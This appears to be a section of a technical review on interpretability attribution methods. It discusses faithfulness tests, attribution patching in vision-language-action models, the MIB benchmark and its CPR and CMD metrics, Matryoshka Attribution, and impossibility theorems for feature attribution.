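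To test this, Nikankin and colleagues copied the vectors of the image tokens from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene, while Qwen2-VL gained 0.3 points on recalling facts. Some of the improvement could have come from searching many pairs of layers for the best result, or from the extra computation itself. But when they did the same with the text versions, the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases.

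## Tests of faithfulness: from single removals to whole sets

A method can do well in one comparison with real interventions and badly in another, because the comparisons can test different properties. Edge attribution patching, for example, was good at finding the right edges but poor at estimating the size of their effects.

### Three tests that can disagree

The strictest test of a single score is to remove the scored item alone and compare the resulting drop in the logit difference with the score. A score of 0.5 passes if the logit difference drops by 0.5.

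A ranking test requires only that items with larger scores have larger contributions. A correlation, such as the 0.81 in Claude 3 Sonnet, is a stricter test because it also depends on the proportions between the scores.

A set test keeps the highest-scoring items, replaces all the others and measures how much of the logit difference remains. The effects of items can interact, so a set chosen using scores that perfectly predict the effect of removing each item alone can still fail this test.

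Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a lead, and the logit difference between "dog" and "cat" is

$$D = 2\min(x_1+x_2,\ 1) + 0.5\,x_3$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the evidence from the dogs and $x_3$ is the evidence from the lead. Each is 1 in the photograph and 0 after replacement, so $D$ starts at 2.5. Removing one dog costs nothing, because the other is enough, and removing the lead costs 0.5. Gradient times input gives exactly these values, so it passes the first two tests perfectly. Integrated gradients gives 1 to each dog and 0.5 to the lead, so it gets both dogs wrong. The set test gives a different result:

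| Ranking | Share of $D$ left with one item | Share left with two items |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, dog, dog (exact removal or gradient) | 20% | 100% |
| Dog, dog, lead (integrated gradients) | 80% | 80% |
| Dog, lead, dog (the best order) | 80% | 100% |

The best order puts one dog first and the other last, even though the two dogs are interchangeable. A method that gives interchangeable items equal scores can produce this order only by breaking a tie.

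Items that work only in combination, like the two inputs to the AND gate, cause the opposite problem. Each scores highly, but keeping only one preserves none of their joint effect.

Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that when edge attribution patching removed about 94% of the edges, it dropped some of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. They then used the same scores only as a loose first filter, and trained a mask to choose a set from the remaining edges. This kept four of those heads, and the circuit's logit difference rose from 3.13 to 3.42. Training the mask on all the edges gave 3.48 but took 2,921 seconds, compared with 1,579 for the combined method and 4 for attribution alone.

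Gu, Nair and colleagues say the heads scored low because they work together with other heads. But they didn't patch the heads individually, so the linear estimate may instead have been too small.

### Attribution patching in two robot models

Even for single interventions, attribution patching can predict effects much more accurately in one model than in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested it on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots. Each contains a vision-language model that processes the camera images and a written instruction, and an action module that uses its output to generate movements.

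They changed the instruction but not the images. The changes included replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then restored the original activations in one layer of the action module at a time. Because the model outputs movements rather than tokens, they measured the squared error between its prediction and the value derived from a recorded demonstration, instead of a logit difference.

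This table compares the estimated effects with those from activation patching on a selection of layers. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of effects, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order:

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

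For π0.5, a straight-line fit to the estimates explains less than 1% of the variance in the real effects. The worst estimates had the wrong sign. In four layers, they were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were strongly negative. The paper defines a negative effect as one where restoring the original activation reduces the error, so these estimates implied that restoring it would do slight harm, when it actually helped considerably.

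Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model and that researchers shouldn't assume it carries over to a new architecture. Even for GR00T, the correlations don't show whether the estimates are the right size.

The study can't show which difference between the models explains why the estimates failed in π0.5 but agreed closely in GR00T. In π0.5, the action module shares attention layers with the vision-language model, while GR00T has separate cross-attention layers, but the models also differ in other ways. The squared error adds some curvature that a logit difference would avoid, although the estimates in GR00T agreed closely despite it. The language model in π0.5 belongs to the Gemma family and its image encoder is a version of SigLIP, so the failure is a reason to check the estimates in Gemma 3 too. The study doesn't show how accurate the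 estimates are for image patches, because it never changed the images.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had usually evaluated circuits with their own tasks, circuit sizes and definitions of faithfulness, which made methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common benchmark for text models. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of task:

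- finding the indirect object in a sentence
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering simple multiple-choice questions, such as the colour of a box that the prompt has just described as brown
- answering multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a hard set

The benchmark pairs every prompt with a fixed contrasting prompt. A method scores the model's components or edges. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and gives all the others their values from the contrasting prompt. It then computes the normalised logit difference introduced earlier, which is 0 if the kept set preserves nothing and 1 if it matches the full model. The target token is the right answer to the original prompt, and the comparison token is the right answer to the contrasting one.

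The benchmark repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two numbers. If $p$ is the proportion of edges kept,

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1\text{Faith}(p)\,dp,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-\text{Faith}(p)\big|\,dp$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher values are better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower values are better. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding components that help the model perform a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

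These are some of the CMD results, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5, indirect object | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

On Qwen2.5, real patching produced much worse sets than the estimates that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. Patching also measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The example of the two dogs shows how the second problem can arise.

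They also trained a model to use a circuit they had designed, so they knew which edges belonged to it. The AUC for recovering those edges was 0.73 with edge attribution patching and 0.28 with real patching, where chance would give 0.5. A score that far below chance suggests that a shortage of examples isn't the whole explanation.

EAP-IG had the best average results on both measures. According to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the best leaderboard entry as of October 2025 combined several versions of edge attribution patching with a learned mask.

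#### Flaws in the area measures

A faithfulness above 1 raises CPR, and a set can reach it by leaving out components that favour the comparison token. A method with a faithfulness of 0 over half the range of sizes and 2 over the other half would have a CPR of 1, the same as a method that matched the model at every size. The first method would have a CMD of 1, and the second would have a CMD of 0.

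Another problem with CPR, which Arora and colleagues point out, is that it measures the area on a linear scale, although the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic one. The range from half the edges to all of them therefore makes up half of the axis, while 0.1% to 5% makes up about a twentieth. As a result, small circuits, which are usually the ones researchers want, barely affect the score. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 once the set includes every edge.

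Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with large negative effects. If a method ranks components by absolute score, these negative components enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is strongest for small sets that contain the negative components but not yet enough positive ones. In larger sets, leaving out the negative components can push faithfulness above 1, which CMD also penalises.

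Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness. For each set size, it calculates the proportion of examples in which the target's logit is still higher than the comparison token's, then averages these proportions over set size on a logarithmic scale. Sizes from 0.1% to 5% therefore get 57% of the weight, and sizes above 50% get 10%. A logit difference of 0.1 counts as much as one of 5, so an exaggerated preference doesn't raise the score, but the measure also can't detect a loss of confidence.

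#### Concepts in latent features

The benchmark's other track tests whether a feature represents a particular step in a calculation. For "17+25=", the hypothesized step is carrying the one. Replacing the carry with its value from "30+47=", where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Researchers choose the features thought to represent the step, swap in their values from the second prompt, and check whether the model gives the predicted answer.

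SAE features were no better for this than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which entries or features to swap. In Gemma 2 2B on the easy science questions, swaps intended to change the answer produced the predicted result in 82% of cases with ordinary entries and 70% with SAE features, averaged over layers. A latent feature can therefore have an accurate attribution score without neatly matching the concept in its label.

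### Matryoshka Attribution

Researchers can search directly for sets that preserve a choice. Learned masks do this, but each mask usually gives a set of one size, and training uses a penalty on the number of items, which needs careful tuning. Arora and colleagues instead learn one ranking by optimising sets of all sizes. They call the method Matryoshka Attribution, or MAttr, because the sets are nested like Russian dolls.

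Every item starts with a score of 0. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Choose a random set size $k$ between 1 and $N-1$, where $N$ is the number of items.
2. Choose an original input and a contrasting input.
3. Give each item $i$ a weight $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c)$, where $s_i$ is its score and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Choose $c$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the model on the original input, but replace each item's value with a mixture: $\alpha_i$ times the value it would now have, plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its value on the contrasting input.
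5. Compute the logit difference and its gradient with respect to the scores, and adjust the scores to raise it.

Suppose three items have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k=1$ their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and for $k=2$ they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every item's weight rises with $k$, but the order stays the same. Keeping the top $k$ items gives a set of any size without retraining.

#### How it relates to gradients

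The first training step gives a version of linear attribution. All the scores are 0 at that point, so every item has the same weight, $t=k/N$. Raising one score raises that item's weight, but $c$ then has to fall slightly to keep the total at $k$. The gradient with respect to a score is therefore

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial s_i}=t(1-t)\Big(G_i-\frac1N\sum_j G_j\Big),\qquad G_i=(a_i-a_i')\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}$$

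where $a_i$ is the value the item would have without its own replacement and $a_i'$ is its value on the contrasting input. $G_i$ is the gradient times the change in value. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the order of the items, so after one step of ordinary gradient descent they have the same ranking as under linear attribution. The gradient comes from a run in which everything is partly replaced, though, and not from the original run.

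Arora and colleagues also prove that averaging this first step over all values of $k$ gives a form of integrated gradients, apart from a small error that shrinks as $N$ grows. The average weights each point $t$ on the path by $6t(1-t)$, so the middle of the path counts most. In the example with two dogs, this average ranks both dogs above the lead, as ordinary integrated gradients does.

In later steps, the weights depend on what the method has already learned, so an item's gradient reflects which other items are likely to be present. This is how MAttr can improve on integrated gradients. It still wouldn't find the best order for the two dogs, because they affect the logit difference in exactly the same way and would receive the same update at every step, though real patches are rarely so interchangeable.

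#### Results on the benchmark

MAttr came first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 on the secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. Arora and colleagues trained MAttr on only 500 pairs of inputs when they scored whole heads and MLPs, with one backward pass for each pair.

The score is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. A method whose sets matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A CPR of 5.6 means the sets produced a far larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does, because they left out components that shift the output towards the other answer. MAttr's training rewards leaving out these components, since it pushes the logit difference up without limit.

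MAttr lost its lead over integrated gradients on compactness, which doesn't reward exaggeration. It was ahead or slightly behind, depending on whether the items were edges, neurons, features or larger components. Choosing small $k$ more often during training put MAttr ahead but lowered its CPR. MAttr also did better overall than two methods that learn masks, even when those methods used about 50 times as much compute to train separate masks for many sizes.

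#### The basenji and the Siamese cat

Arora and colleagues also tried MAttr on the earlier photograph of a basenji and a Siamese cat, using the same logit difference and mean-colour replacement. The classifier was a vision transformer that divides the picture into 196 patches. Training took 2,000 steps, or about 30 seconds on one GPU.

The highest scores fell on the dog's face and paws, and the lowest on the cat's face and ears. Keeping only the highest-scoring 2% of patches (three or four) was enough to make basenji the classifier's first choice among all 1,000 classes. MAttr also did best on a set test that used the same range of set sizes as the benchmark. The other methods included AttnLRP, KernelSHAP, and an attention method by Chefer and colleagues. KernelSHAP needed 65,536 runs with random sets of patches and took about 55 seconds.

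The test used a single photograph, and MAttr trained on that same photograph with nearly the same objective that the test measured. Arora and colleagues say that the result only confirms that the method works on a vision transformer. The result also doesn't show how large each patch's contribution is. Researchers could use the same procedure on the 256 image tokens of a vision-language model, but they would have to repeat the training for every picture and every pair of tokens.

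### An impossibility theorem and a reply

The attractive mathematical properties of integrated gradients don't guarantee that its scores can be used to answer a practical question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the total change in the output) and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the same score as it would from its own function alone.

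Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem shows that for some models, the scores from any such method are no better than random guessing for predicting how the output responds to changes near the actual input.

A model with one input illustrates the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be 1, and compare

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 0.75\\ 3-2x & x>0.75\end{cases}$$

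Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But raising the input slightly above 1 increases $f$ and decreases $g$, so you can't tell from the score which way the output will move. By linearity, the same argument applies separately to each input of a model that adds up many such functions.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that change direction in this way, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It doesn't show that every network behaves like $g$, or that the scores are useless for every purpose. In this example, the score of 1 correctly gives the effect of replacing the input with 0. The plain gradient correctly shows that $g$ is falling at 1, but gradient times input gives −2 for the removal, which has the wrong sign.

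A score can mislead when it is applied to a different intervention from the one it describes. A score for replacing a patch with a black square may give no information about the effect of blurring the patch or making the muzzle slightly smaller. In experiments on images, the researchers found that complete and linear methods often performed close to random guessing, and that the plain gradient sometimes did better. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

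Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to MAttr. The method isn't complete, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the weights unchanged, so the scores can't be required to add up to a particular total. It isn't linear either, because with only one item, the set size alone determines the weight, so the score would stay at 0 whatever the function was.

Random scores don't meet the theorem's assumptions either, so a method isn't accurate just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The stronger part of the reply is that MAttr optimises the outcome the user cares about, which is the kind of solution recommended in the paper that presents the theorem. This is true when the user wants a set of items that preserves the model's choice. A ranking trained to find such a set still doesn't show what a small change to one patch would do.

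*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. The two dogs give a sense of the problem, because scores of 0 match the effect of removing either dog but not the effect of removing both. The paper therefore scores groups of inputs, so the pair of dogs can have its own score.

### Stability across prompts and settings

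An attribution can be accurate for one prompt and misleading as a general description of how the model performs a task. The RelP results from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* showed that heads and MLPs recur across a task's examples far more than neurons do. The pattern was similar with EAP-IG. Heads and MLPs that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up 88.6% of each example's circuit, compared with 3.9% for neurons. But heads and MLPs that appeared in every example made up only 38.5% of the circuit on average.

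The stable components were not specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with RelP. Many of the shared components were MLPs, which the model seems to need for almost everything. By contrast, ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's, although few of those neurons recurred from example to example.

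A method can therefore be stable because it keeps finding parts that every task needs, and it can be correct without being stable if the model uses different neurons for different examples. Explaining one answer about one photograph requires scores that are accurate for that case, while a claim about how a model recognises dogs requires evidence from many photographs.

The replacement values also affect which components a method finds. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, Mueller and colleagues got a CMD of 0.03 when they calculated the scores with contrasting prompts and 0.29 when they used average activations. The test itself used contrasting prompts, so the result shows that scores calculated with one kind of replacement can do badly in a test with another. It doesn't prove that contrasting prompts are better in general.

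When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components, MAttr and the weaker gradient methods gave largely similar rankings for attention heads but not for MLPs. RelP's improvement over the plain gradient was also largest for MLPs.

*Beyond Patching* cites evidence that rewording a prompt or changing the contrasting input can change the circuit, and proposes a method that needs no contrasting input. The method averages the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt and finds directions that the averages from different prompts share. It scores heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to these directions. On 12 tasks in two small language models, it performed about as well as or better than edge attribution patching and its variants. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, researchers had already identified all ten of its highest-ranked heads.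 Averaging over paraphrases suits claims about a task, but it would hide a head that matters only for one wording.

Retraining a model can also change the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. In photographs, for example, a dog's muzzle and ears nearly always appear together, so one model may rely mainly on the muzzle and an equally accurate one mainly on the ears. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then be wrong about one of them or leave the muzzle and ears unranked relative to each other.
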